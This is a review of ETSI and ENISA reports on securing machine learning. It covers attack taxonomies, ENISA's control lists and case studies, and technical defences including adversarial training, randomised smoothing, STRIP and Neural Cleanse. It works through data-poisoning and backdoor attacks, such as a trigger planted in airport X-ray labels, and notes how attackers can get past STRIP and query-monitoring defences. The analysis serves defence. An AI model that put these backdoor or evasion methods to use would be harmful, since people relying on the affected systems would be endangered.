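This helps with attacks that have several steps. An intruder may have to intercept someone's data to impersonate them, and then impersonate them to corrupt other data. A taxonomy lists interception, impersonation and corruption but cannot show that one makes the next possible. Attacks on machine learning often work this way. A spammer might copy a company's spam filter, try thousands of messages on the copy, and send the company's customers the ones that get through. If the company knows that extraction can lead to evasion, it has a reason to limit queries even if it doesn't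 mind people copying the filter.

ETSI also illustrated the idea with an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ, where no β is zero

Y is the field that the ontology explains, each X is a concept, each β is that concept's relationship to Y, and µ stands for unknown concepts. The equation leaves out most of what makes an ontology useful. A number might show how strongly threat agents affect security, but it can't show that they enact threats. The sum also leaves out relations between two concepts, such as the one between extraction and evasion.

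The most practical part of the report is a scheme that sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants a model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. "Do" covers evasion, where the attacker controls the input but not the model. "Learn" covers poisoning and backdoors, where the attacker controls the data or the model. "Reveal" covers stealing a model and finding out about its training data.

ETSI also considered how AI affects risk. Its existing method calculates risk by multiplying the impact of an attack by its likelihood, which depends on the knowledge, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. ETSI argued that attackers' use of AI raises the likelihood of an attack but doesn't change its impact. For example, a fraudulent email does the same damage whether a person or an AI writes it, but an AI can write thousands of convincing ones.

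The stated aim of the ontology was to define an AI threat and show how it differs from other threats, but the ontology only partly succeeded. The formal model defines an AI threat agent as one that can observe the results of an attack and adapt, which a competent human attacker also does. This definition describes attackers who use AI, whereas the Problem Statement was mostly about attacks on AI. The formal model has no separate classes for training data, labels or triggers, so the relation between poisoning and a backdoor appears only in the prose. ETSI strongly recommended rewriting its underlying risk method as an ontology but left it in its old form.

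ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) replaced some of this description with requirements, which it can state using "shall" because it is a Technical Specification (TS 104 050). An analyst who claims to comply must consider AI as a possible threat agent, attack, weakness and vulnerability, in both attack and defence. The analyst must also model a hostile AI agent as a "specialisation" of a threat agent, where the 2022 report had called it an "instance". "Specialisation" is more accurate because it refers to a narrower class rather than a single thing, and there can be many AI threat agents.

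ETSI made the international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, a necessary reference, but kept its own definition of AI. It added definitions of terms such as artificial general intelligence, and notes on poisoning. According to one note, poisoning can bias a system even if the original data had no bias. An attack can therefore cause bias, which ETSI had mostly treated as separate from security in 2020.

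It also removed the chapter on risk assessment and the section on ontologies for connected devices. The text still directs readers to clause 5 for more on risk management, but clause 5 now covers the threat landscape. The "do, learn, reveal" scheme is unchanged.

### Mislabelled images in both schemes

ENISA published its own shorter classification of attacks in its 2021 report on securing machine learning algorithms. It treated backdoors as a type of poisoning and used the term "oracle" for attacks that probe a model with queries.

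Suppose an airport is training a model to find knives in X-ray images of bags, and someone at the labelling company wants to help smugglers. This person labels 1,000 images of bags with knives as "safe". The model learns from these images and misses many knives. The airport will probably notice when it tests the model on other images of knives.

Alternatively, the attacker edits a metal star into the 1,000 images before labelling them "safe", and leaves the other knife images unchanged. The model learns that a bag with a star is safe. It still finds knives in bags without a star, so it passes the airport's tests. A smuggler who packs a metal star next to a knife can get through.

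ETSI's Problem Statement treats poisoning and backdoors that use poisoning as separate attacks. It links poisoning to integrity or availability, depending on the stage, and backdoors to integrity during training, use and upgrades. ETSI's ontology, which sorts attacks into "do, learn, reveal", puts both under "learn" because the attacker teaches the model something false. On this point, the ontology is closer to ENISA's 2021 classification, which puts both under poisoning, than to the Problem Statement.

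| Attack | ETSI, 2020 | ETSI, 2022 | ENISA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images without a trigger | Poisoning | Learn | Poisoning |
| Mislabelled images with a trigger | Backdoor | Learn | Poisoning |
| Copying a model by querying it | Reverse engineering | Reveal | Oracle |

ENISA's grouping is more useful than ETSI's 2020 distinction if the airport wants to stop tampering, because one careful check of the labels could catch both attacks. ETSI's distinction matters more if the airport wants to know whether its finished model is safe, because a good test score is some evidence against the first attack but almost none against the second. The distinction also shows that the airport has another chance to stop a backdoor. The smuggler still has to bring the star, so staff could search some bags by hand regardless of the model's output.

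The categories for stolen information also differ in that "oracle" describes a method and "reveal" describes a goal. If an intruder breaks into the airport's server and copies the model file, the attack fits "reveal" but not "oracle". The intruder never queried the model, so a limit on queries would not have helped.

### The reissued Problem Statement

ETSI (2025) published a new version of the Problem Statement, TR 104 221, in January of that year and described it as replacing the original. Most of the text is the same.

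ETSI's biggest change was to its description of real attacks. In 2020 it wrote that practical attacks with enough motive and impact were less common than theoretical ones. In 2025 it wrote that people were increasingly observing such attacks, and cited ENISA's forecast of threats for 2030 to say that they would become more damaging and more feasible. However, ETSI was referring particularly to generative AI and impersonation, such as deepfakes, so the new statement is mainly about attackers who use AI. ETSI also kept its remark that many attacks on AI are only of academic interest.

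ETSI added references to the AI Act, including the duty to test high-risk systems and the Act's definition of an AI system, which ETSI considered consistent with its own definition of AI. It also warned that the spread of specialised chips could lead people to use AI for unsuitable jobs, and described the offensive chatbot as part of a wider problem for the security of society.

ETSI added "Results" to the list of stages, between deployment and updates, but did not explain it. The table of properties at risk still has the original eight stages.

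ETSI left the four attack types and all the cases unchanged and added no entry for prompt injection. The section on reverse engineering still introduces the 2018 study with the words "More recently".

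## Which controls did ENISA recommend?

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) contains the list of controls that the agency had promised a year earlier. The 37 controls range from standard access rules to methods for finding poisoned training data. In 2023, ENISA fitted them into a wider framework and published studies on securing two systems, one that reads X-rays and one that forecasts electricity demand.

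### How ENISA compiled the list

ENISA relied mainly on a literature review. It analysed more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and used them to draft a classification of machine learning algorithms. It then interviewed members of its AI working group and revised the draft. Next it chose threats, starting from its 2020 report, and looked for vulnerabilities that each threat could exploit. Finally, it took controls specific to machine learning from research papers and most of the others from ISO 27001/2 and NIST 800-53, an international and an American collection of security measures. The working group reviewed the results, but nobody tested the controls as part of the study.

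The classification covers 40 common algorithms according to the main text, but the annex lists 42. ENISA sorted them by field (images, language and speech, or "classic data science"), by type of data and by how they learn. Supervised algorithms learn from labelled examples, unsupervised ones find patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning works by trial and error. ENISA also recorded whether a person can understand an algorithm's decisions and whether the algorithm gives a probability with each answer.

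ENISA meant the classification to link threats to controls, but it does little to connect them. ENISA concluded that every control can apply to every algorithm, and that only some ways of implementing the controls are specific to one type, such as neural networks. This limits the effect of some mistakes in the annex, which, for example, lists MobileNet, a family of neural networks that people mostly use to classify images, as an unsupervised method for sorting data into groups.

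### From threats to vulnerabilities

ENISA cut the 74 threats in its 2020 report to six, with seven sub-threats. It dropped threats such as floods and earthquakes, which affect the infrastructure that supports a model.

| Threat | Sub-threats |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial examples made with inside knowledge of the model |
| Oracle (probing a model with queries) | None |
| Poisoning | Label modification |
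| Model or data disclosure | Data disclosure; model disclosure |
| Compromise of components, such as software libraries | None |
| Failure or malfunction | Human error; denial of service; unreported security incidents |

Denial-of-service attacks include "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model compute for as long as possible. If enough of them arrive, other users can't get an answer.

ENISA also marked the stages at which each threat can occur, using a shorter lifecycle of ten stages. It listed label modification under data collection, cleaning and pre-processing as well as training. This puts the bank employee's relabelling of fraudulent payments at the right stage, which the 2020 report did not do.

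ENISA then listed vulnerabilities for each threat. A model is more vulnerable to evasion, for example, if its design is widely known, because an attacker can study the same design independently. It is also more vulnerable if the attacker fully controls the inputs.

Many of the vulnerabilities ENISA lists are just missing controls. For example, one is "Lack of training based on adversarial attacks", and its control is to add adversarial examples to the training data. This works well as a checklist, but it can make a company overconfident. A company that has trained its model on a few adversarial examples no longer has the listed vulnerability, even if attackers can still fool the model easily.

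### The three groups of controls

ENISA divided the controls into 11 organisational, 10 technical and 16 specific to machine learning.

The organisational controls mostly bring machine learning under rules that a company already has. ENISA began many of the definitions of these controls with "As all applications". One control is to give people only the access they need, so a customer who can submit inputs to a model can't see its configuration. Others are to document the assumptions behind a model, include it in the company's inventory of assets, and collect the logs an incident response team would need after an attack.

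The technical controls are also familiar from ordinary security. Developers should check software libraries for known vulnerabilities and check any model from the internet before reusing it. If they test a model on real customer records, they should protect the test system as carefully as the live one. Once the model is in use, they should watch for sudden changes in its behaviour. A risk analysis should consider who might want to attack the system, how sensitive its data is and who hosts it.

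The third group has the more unusual measures. Developers can add random noise to inputs, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict how the model will respond. They can train a second, smaller network to recognise adversarial examples, or choose a type of model that is less easily fooled by adversarial examples made for other models. They can also show users only the model's answer, without its probability, because small changes in the probability help an attacker find an input that works. ENISA warned that attackers can sometimes get around this last control by making more queries.

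Some controls do not match the name of their group. ENISA put methods for removing suspicious training examples under technical controls, although only machine learning systems need them, and put staff awareness training under controls specific to machine learning.

ENISA did not rank the 37 controls, and it assigned 22 of them to every stage of the lifecycle. It left each organisation to set priorities through a risk assessment. In 2020, it had also left the priorities among threats to risk assessment.

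### Following poisoning through the list

The airport whose labelling company employs a smuggler's accomplice is a good test of ENISA's list of controls. Suppose the 1,000 mislabelled images are in a training set of 100,000.

ENISA listed 11 vulnerabilities and 13 controls for poisoning, plus one more vulnerability for label modification. Several of the controls, such as strong authentication and staff awareness, are general. The table shows the controls that deal most directly with the data and the model, with their implementation examples from Annex C.

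| Vulnerability | Control | Examples of implementation |
|---|---|---|
| The model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design | Bagging, TRIM |
| Too little data to withstand poisoning | Enlarge the training dataset | Data augmentation |
| Use of uncontrolled data | Control all data | Data sanitisation, RONI, human review |
| No detection of poisoned examples | Clean the training dataset | Data sanitisation, RONI, human review |
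| No check for poisoning | Check the model after evaluation | STRIP |
| Unreliable sources of labels | Use reliable sources | Review the inventory of connections to external systems |

Bagging trains several models on different random samples of the data and combines their answers. It helps most when there are few poisoned images, because some models then see hardly any of them. TRIM repeatedly fits a model to the examples that agree best with each other and ignores the rest. Researchers designed it for models that predict numbers, such as house prices, so it doesn't directly suit the airport.

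Enlarging the dataset is meant to reduce the share of poisoned images. If the airport adds 100,000 honestly labelled images, that share falls from 1% to 0.5%. But ENISA's only example of how to do this is data augmentation, which usually means making altered copies of existing images, such as rotated ones. If the airport copies every image once, it has 2,000 poisoned images out of 200,000, which is still 1%. ENISA also noted that a larger dataset helps less against backdoors than against attacks that reduce a model's accuracy.

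RONI stands for "reject on negative impact". The airport would train the model with and without a batch of images and reject the batch if it made the model less accurate. This could catch the plain mislabelled knives if the airport can measure accuracy on images whose labels it trusts. RONI would probably miss the metal star backdoor, which does not make the model less accurate on ordinary bags. For that, the airport would need a check for hidden triggers, such as STRIP. ENISA warned in a footnote that STRIP can be very slow and may be infeasible for large datasets.

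The chain is weakest at label modification, the part that fits this attack best. The only control there is to use reliable sources, and Annex C's example of how to do so is to manage connections with external systems and keep a complete inventory of them. That might help keep intruders out, but it would not expose a dishonest employee of a company the airport has hired.

ENISA makes a better suggestion, selective checks by people, in its definition of another control, on controlling all data. If 1% of the labels are wrong, an independent expert who looks at 500 random images will find about five wrong labels, and five knives labelled "safe" should be enough to start an investigation.

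### What the controls cost

ENISA was open about the fact that some controls conflict with other things that people want from a model.

Explainability can conflict with security. ENISA recommended models that people can understand, even if developers have to simplify them, partly because data protection law can require explanations. But a model that is easy to understand may also be easy to fool. For example, a fraudster who learns that a bank's model flags foreign payments above €500 can avoid the flag by sending €499.

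Another trade-off is between privacy and performance. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A training method satisfies the standard definition if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who sees the model learns almost nothing about whether the record was there. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, a much weaker guarantee. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training, and a lower ε requires more noise. ENISA warned that this can greatly reduce a model's performance. It recommended differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but did not suggest a value for ε or a way to choose one.

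ENISA advised developers to limit what outsiders can learn about a model, for example by not publishing it, but acknowledged that users and machine learning teams sometimes want open models. It added that attackers often need very little information, so a company that keeps its model secret may lose the benefits of openness without gaining much security.

ENISA also recommended federated learning as a way to avoid sharing data. It did not mention that federated learning can give attackers a new way to poison a model, a risk ETSI had pointed out a year earlier.

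The report ends with three cautions. First, there is "no silver bullet" for attacks specific to machine learning. Attackers who adapt to a control can sometimes bypass it, though the control may still make their work harder. Second, researchers do not evaluate these controls in a standardised way, so nobody can compare them properly. ENISA wanted common benchmarks and wanted them enforced so that organisations would use the best-performing methods. Third, controls often reduce performance.

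The second caution is the most serious for the list itself. For evasion, Annex C lists five kinds of adversarial training and six ways to make a model's design more resilient, all proposed by researchers, but it doesn't show which work best, so developers still have to find that out themselves.

### A competing classification

Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, criticised earlier classifications, including ENISA's, for not classifying vulnerabilities exhaustively by asset and for leaving out newer attacks, such as those that exhaust a system's resources and some that leak information.

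The first criticism is fair. ENISA's tables in the 2021 report link vulnerabilities to threats and controls but not to assets, so an engineer responsible for a dataset can't look up everything that might go wrong with it. The second criticism is only partly fair. ENISA had included sponge examples, but not poisoning attacks that slow a model down or make it store secrets for an attacker to extract. In 2020 ETSI had described a poisoning attack that hides patients' records in a model, although Kawamoto and colleagues wrote that no earlier classification had dealt with attacks of these kinds.

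The classification by Kawamoto and colleagues is narrower than ENISA's in other ways. It covers only supervised learning on centralised data and leaves conventional threats, such as theft of a model file, to existing security standards. But they marked the controls that researchers had not studied enough. ENISA's list would be more useful with similar marks, given ENISA's own caution about evaluation.

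They also argued that developers should not rely on the model to protect itself, since no known algorithm produces a model that gets every adversarial example right. They advised companies to add protection elsewhere in the system, for example by restricting who can submit inputs. ENISA's mix of ordinary and specialised controls follows the same logic.

### The three layers

ENISA next put its controls into a wider framework. The Commission had asked it to identify good practice and find out what national authorities were doing. Polemi and Praça (2023) explained in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* that the two earlier reports did not fully cover the AI lifecycle, the infrastructure around it or the supply chain.

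The framework has three layers. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to monitor its customers' smart meters.

- **Foundations:** The company first secures the networks, servers and data on which the model depends. It assesses risks, follows general security standards and complies with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation.
- **AI-specific practices:** It then deals with threats such as poisoning and evasion, and with social threats such as bias. Because a model can change after deployment, the company has to repeat its risk assessment throughout the model's life. Many of the 2021 controls belong here.
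- **Sector practices:** Finally, it follows guidance written for the energy industry. Polemi and Praça also covered health, cars and telecommunications.

The order is sensible because adversarial training is of little use if an intruder can replace the model. Polemi and Praça cited a survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Only about three of them (2.1%) reported evasion attacks, and about two (1.4%) reported poisoning. Most of the attacks they reported were on ordinary infrastructure, though some victims of poisoning may not have noticed it.

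The third layer is the thinnest. It mostly lists other organisations' documents, not all of which are about security. The health list, for example, includes a standard that defines AI terms. Polemi and Praça also described high-risk AI systems as those that process personal data, but the AI Act defines them differently. A shop's mailing list tool may process personal data without being high-risk.

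### The survey of national authorities

Polemi and Praça sent a questionnaire to national authorities responsible for cybersecurity or AI and received 10 responses. Its 30 questions covered five policy areas: skills, research and innovation, cooperation, infrastructure and regulation. According to the text, 14 were mandatory, but the charts mark 19.

The authorities knew about the problem but had done little that was specific to AI. Two published guidance on security and risk management during the AI lifecycle. Three offered test facilities, but only for information technology in general. Three expected organisations to report AI incidents through the normal channels, and one respondent had never registered an AI incident. None reported a course on AI security. No authority reported anything specific to AI on several questions, including whether it had auditors for AI security and how it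 evaluated AI security.

Polemi and Praça concluded that readiness was low, which is probably right, but the survey is weak evidence for how low. They did not state how many authorities they had contacted, and those that replied may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. Authorities that left a question blank may have had no policy, or no time to answer. Many of the questions were also based on the AI Act, which was still a proposal, and several authorities were reasonably waiting for the law before deciding what to do.

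They recommended repeating the survey periodically. More recently, ENISA (2026) gave national authorities initial recommendations on a different problem, how to develop the capabilities to face threats that move at machine speed.

### A clinic that looks for osteoporosis

ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023) applies the controls to an imaginary radiology practice that wants to find osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, more quickly. The practice downloads an image recognition model trained by a large technology company and retrains the last layers on X-rays of its own former patients, which radiologists have labelled. A computer at the practice then sends each new patient's X-ray, age, sex and body mass index to the model on a cloud server. The model returns the probability that the patient has osteoporosis, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

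ENISA first considered what the practice most needs to protect. Availability matters little, because radiologists can read the X-rays themselves if the system is down for a few days. Integrity and confidentiality are critical, since altered data could lead to the wrong treatment and a leak could expose patients' illnesses to insurers or employers. The practice also needs good records of who did what, in case a patient sues.

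ENISA then identified 13 threats. Five are security threats: evasion, poisoning, human error, data disclosure and compromise of the system's components. The other eight are breaches of data protection principles, such as selling patients' data or keeping it too long.

The scenario makes some attacks harder. An evasion attack would require someone to break into the scanner or its software and add noise to the images. For poisoning, ENISA imagined a malicious radiologist who mislabels images, perhaps because of prejudice, fear of losing their job to AI, or a bribe from a competing practice.

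ENISA chose 29 controls, and for each one it considered the effect on performance and privacy.

| Control | What the practice does | Cost, according to ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain components | Audits and updates the scanner, servers and software | Hours offline; a faulty update could cause wrong diagnoses |
| Enlarge the training dataset | Uses several years of scans | More personal data for a thief to steal |
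| Control all data | Removes unusual records, more than once | Possible delays; more handling of patients' data |
| Manage access rights | Gives each role only the access it needs | Could lock out staff who need to fix a fault |
| Secure data in transit | Encrypts images between the scanner, the model and storage | None |
| Add adversarial examples | Trains the model on altered images | None |
| Choose a resilient design | Uses defensive distillation | None |
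| Check for poisoning | Uses STRIP | None |

This is more helpful than the general list because it relates each drawback to what the practice needs. A few hours offline would be serious for many systems but hardly matters here. The larger danger is an update that changes the model's answers without anyone noticing. The entry on training data also shows a conflict between security, which is a reason to keep scans for many years, and data protection law, which requires the practice to delete them when it no longer needs them.

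The last three rows are harder to believe. In 2021, ENISA warned that controls often reduce performance and that STRIP in particular could be very slow. In the 2023 study, it stated that adversarial training, distillation and STRIP have no effect on performance, but gave no measurements and didn't explain the change. The practice might not mind if STRIP was slow, since it would run the check before using the model. But patients would be harmed if adversarial training made the model miss more cases of osteoporosis.

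The malicious radiologist is also a difficult case for these controls. Encryption doesn't help, because the labels are already wrong when the data leaves the radiologist's computer. Access rules don't help much either, because radiologists need permission to label images. A filter for unusual records may miss a normal X-ray with a wrong label, and STRIP is designed to detect hidden triggers rather than wrong labels. More data would help if honest colleagues had labelled most of it.

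ENISA called for a second radiologist to check the labels when it discussed the data protection principle that personal data must be accurate. That principle is intended to protect patients' privacy, but it may also be the practice's best defence against poisoning.

The 29 controls omit some of the 2021 list, including differential privacy and the advice to withhold the model's probability. Omitting that advice makes sense because the radiologist needs the probability, but the absence of differential privacy is more surprising in a study of medical privacy. ENISA did not list oracle attacks among the threats, and its examples of data disclosure all involve an attacker who gains access to a database or computer. It did not consider whether someone could query the model to find out whose X-rays were in the training data. That risk may be small if only the practice's own computer can query the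 model, but it would grow if the practice sold access to other clinics.

ENISA was also inconsistent about the X-rays of the practice's former patients, describing them as anonymised in one table and pseudonymised in another. If they are pseudonymised, someone with the right key could still identify the patients. Data protection law covers pseudonymised data but not truly anonymous data, so the difference affects how long the practice may keep the X-rays.

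The study partly addresses the first criticism by Kawamoto and colleagues, whether or not ENISA intended it to. One table links each vulnerability to threats, the people involved and assets such as the scanner or the model. Staff who look after the scanner can use the table to find the weaknesses that concern them, such as poor management of access rights.

### Forecasting electricity demand

ENISA's June 2023 announcement, *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, also lists a companion study on forecasting demand on electricity grids. According to the European Commission, both studies treat security and privacy as equally important and closely related, and conclude that each system needs its own balance between functionality, security and privacy. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks* reports that ENISA's director,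 Juhan Lepassaar, made a similar point about security and performance.

A grid operator could easily reach a different balance from the clinic with the same list of controls. Operators have to match supply to demand continuously, so they may be unable to go several days without forecasts, and taking the system offline for an update could be expensive. Detailed meter readings can reveal when people are at home, but an operator can often forecast from a district's total demand. It may therefore be able to delete household records, whereas the clinic would have to keep a separate X-ray for each patient.

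## Which technical defences did ETSI survey, and do they work?

Nine months before ENISA published its list of controls, ETSI surveyed much of the same research. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), or GR SAI 005, covers defences for deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and gives the known weaknesses of many of them. It is a literature review, so ETSI relied on other researchers' experiments. ETSI (2021) announced the report that May and linked it to the threats in ENISA's 2020 report and ETSI's own Problem Statement.

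### Two kinds of defence

ETSI sorted the defences by the attack they address and by whether they change the model. Retraining changes the model's parameters, for example, while a program that inspects inputs before they reach the model does not.

| Attack | Defences that change the model | Defences that leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Better data, removing suspicious examples, limiting their effect during training | Combining several models' answers |
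| Backdoor | Better data, finding triggers in the training data, repairing the model | Detecting or disabling triggers in inputs, testing the model for a backdoor |
| Evasion | Processing the data, hardening the model, measuring its robustness | Detecting adversarial examples, cleaning inputs, combining several models' answers |
| Model stealing | Watermarks that prove ownership | Query limits, detecting theft, vaguer answers, fingerprints |
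| Data extraction | Removing private details from the data, training with privacy guarantees | Query limits, vaguer confidence scores |

Data extraction covers membership inference and model inversion.

A hospital that buys a sealed diagnostic model, for example, can't retrain it and so can use only the defences in the last column. But ETSI wrote that when nobody can update a deployed model, "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible". This must be a slip, because ETSI defined these mitigations as the ones that modify the model.

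ETSI chose to judge defences against training attacks by the model's accuracy, its robustness and the overhead the defence adds. But it gave almost no figures, and phrases such as "quite promising" don't help a developer choose between two methods. It also said researchers were still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with each other, so a company that combines several can't assume that each will work as well as it does alone.

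### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the best-known defences against evasion. Developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. For a model that reads road signs, one round of training has three steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures of signs.
2. For each picture, search for a small change that makes the model's error as large as possible.
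3. Adjust the model so that it is more likely to label the changed pictures correctly.

Madry and colleagues studied this method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures the model's error and E is the average over all the data. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, no larger than ε, to make the error as large as possible. The developer chooses θ to make the average of that worst-case error as small as possible.

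Nobody can try every possible change, so Madry and colleagues used a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). It shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit, and repeats. A ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

Madry and colleagues found that network size matters for adversarial training. They also warned against training only on adversarial examples made for other, similar networks, because an attacker who knows the model can still reliably fool it using projected gradient descent (PGD).

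ETSI thought adversarial training with PGD worked well compared with other defences, even against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. But it wrote that the method "only guarantees a certain level of robustness", which is not enough for some uses. The word "guarantees" is too strong, because PGD can miss the most harmful change to an input, which a better search might find.

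The method relies on attackers making the kind of change the model trained on. The formula covers only changes no larger than ε, although *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes the method as making models robust to any class of attack. A common test sets ε so that the attacker can shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A sticker on a stop sign changes fewer pixels but alters them much more, so good results in this test are little evidence that a car will read the stickered sign correctly.

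### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes it possible to prove that certain attacks will fail. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture has little effect on how many copies get each answer, because the noise masks most of it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R can alter the result of this vote, where

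R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here, σ is the amount of noise, pA is the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a noisy copy of the input, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

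R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. If values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), an attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture can alter each value by about 0.012, or three steps out of 255. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, the same length allows less than half a step per value. Turning a 10 by 10 pixel patch from black to white is a change of length 17, so the proof doesn't cover stickers.

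Developers can't get a large guarantee just by adding noise. Doubling σ to 1 would double R to 1.28 if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise. If pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, R is about 0.52, which is less than the 0.64 at σ = 0.5.

Smoothing also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misreads a sign in fog and gives the same wrong answer for most of the noisy copies, the formula certifies that answer. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer, guaranteed against changes of length 0.5, for 49% of the pictures.

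The method needs a lot of computation every time it is used, because the guarantee applies to a vote on many noisy copies of each new input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 copies to certify each picture. ETSI's description is misleading on this point. It says that developers use the most likely answers for noisy data to train a final model, which suggests that most of the work is over before anyone uses the model. The system also estimates the probabilities from a sample, so there is a small chance that a guarantee is wrong.

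ETSI also described programs that check a network's robustness using logic rather than sampling. The exact ones worked only on small networks. Others used approximations to handle networks of practical size, so they can fail to certify a robust model.

All these proofs depend on a mathematical measure of how much an input has changed, and ETSI warned that the usual measures don't match human perception very well. It added that an attacker can exploit a model that is too stable. For example, if a few added strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a model that ignores small changes may still read it as a 3.

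### STRIP

STRIP is a defence against backdoors that looks for triggers in inputs while the model is in use. Consider again the airport whose model treats any bag with a metal star as safe. When a bag goes through the scanner, the system overlays other X-ray images on the picture of the bag and gives each blended image to the model. It then measures how uncertain the model is, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

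Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. If it gives "safe" and "knife" 50% each, the entropy is 1. If it gives "safe" 99%, the entropy is about 0.08.

Blending should make the model's predictions for an ordinary bag uncertain, so their average entropy is high. The model labels a bag with a star "safe" whatever the system overlays, so the average is low. The airport flags every bag whose average falls below a threshold, which it sets using trusted bags. If it accepts false alarms for 1% of ordinary bags and scans 20,000 a day, staff have to search about 200 by hand.

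ETSI noted that STRIP works without access to the model's parameters, so the airport could use it even on a model it had bought. But it also pointed out that most methods of this kind need several queries to check one input. With 100 overlays, each bag takes about 100 times as much computation.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works on almost any picture and survives blending, which ETSI acknowledged isn't always true. If the attacker trains the model to respond to the star only when it is next to a laptop, the overlays may hide that combination, leaving the entropy normal. An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the model to give uncertain predictions for blended pictures that contain the star.

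Most of the airport's bags are safe, and one safe bag overlaid on another still looks safe, so even a bag without a trigger could produce predictions with low entropy. To avoid this, the airport would have to use overlays that contain knives.

ENISA listed STRIP as a check on a model after evaluation. But STRIP examines inputs, so it can't find the backdoor until it is run on a picture with the trigger. The airport could run it on the training images, some of which contain the star, unless a supplier had trained the model and kept the data.

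### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in the model itself, so a company can use it before an attacker supplies a trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave the example of a face recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. Without a backdoor, it takes a large change to make the model mistake every other person for Gates. With one, a small symbol is enough. Neural Cleanse searches for such shortcuts:

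1. Choose one of the model's possible answers, such as "Bill Gates".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model give this answer to nearly every clean picture.
3. Do the same for every other answer.
4. Compare the sizes of the patches. An unusually small one suggests a backdoor.
5. Add that patch to clean pictures, give them the correct labels and retrain the model, so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

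Suppose a model recognises seven people, and the patches cover 12, 90, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 98, and the median distance from it is 7. Wang and colleagues score each patch by dividing its distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, which is about 10.4 here. The 12-pixel patch is 86 pixels from the median and scores about 8.3, well above their threshold of 2. None of the others scores more than 1.2.

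ETSI put Neural Cleanse in both halves of its framework because searching for a backdoor doesn't change the model, but retraining to remove one does. A company that can't retrain a model can still search it for a backdoor and stop using it if it has one.

The method assumes a small trigger, and ETSI warned that it fails when triggers vary in size. If an attacker used a faint pattern covering the whole picture, the patch for the attacker's chosen answer might be no smaller than the patches for other answers.

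Comparing patch sizes also can't work for the airport's model, because it has only two possible outputs. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so both patches score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Poisoned data, stolen models and private records

ETSI was pessimistic about defences against poisoning. It wrote that RONI, which tests whether each training example makes the model less accurate, is slow and performs worse than later methods. TRIM does much better, but only for linear regression. Gradient shaping, which limits how strongly unusual examples can affect training, adds almost no computing time but cannot stop the strongest attacks.

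One method groups the training data by source and tests each group as a whole, which would suit the airport's problem with a dishonest labeller fairly well. If 20 people labelled the images, the airport would need about 20 tests rather than 100,000, and the dishonest labeller's wrong labels would stand out more because they would be in the same group. This only works if the airport has accurate records of who labelled what.

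ETSI also suggested a simpler check, ordinary testing, which should reveal poisoning if the data is stable, the company rarely updates the model, and the tests cover each category separately. A model that screens bags can miss half the knives and still be 99% accurate overall if few bags contain one. Spam filters are harder to protect because they constantly need new data, and much of it comes from spammers.

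Defences against model stealing mostly slow the theft or make it easier to detect. PRADA, for example, checks whether a customer's queries follow a normal pattern. ETSI reported that PRADA detected all previous extraction attacks without false alarms, but that a thief could get past it by imitating ordinary customers. Rounding a model's confidence scores helped protect decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions) but not some other models.

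Watermarking helps an owner prove that someone has stolen a model. The developer plants a backdoor by training the model to give a strange answer to a few secret inputs, for example to classify a cat with a certain logo as an aeroplane. If a competitor's model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy. Watermarking doesn't prevent theft, and it is useless if the thief never lets anyone else query the copy.

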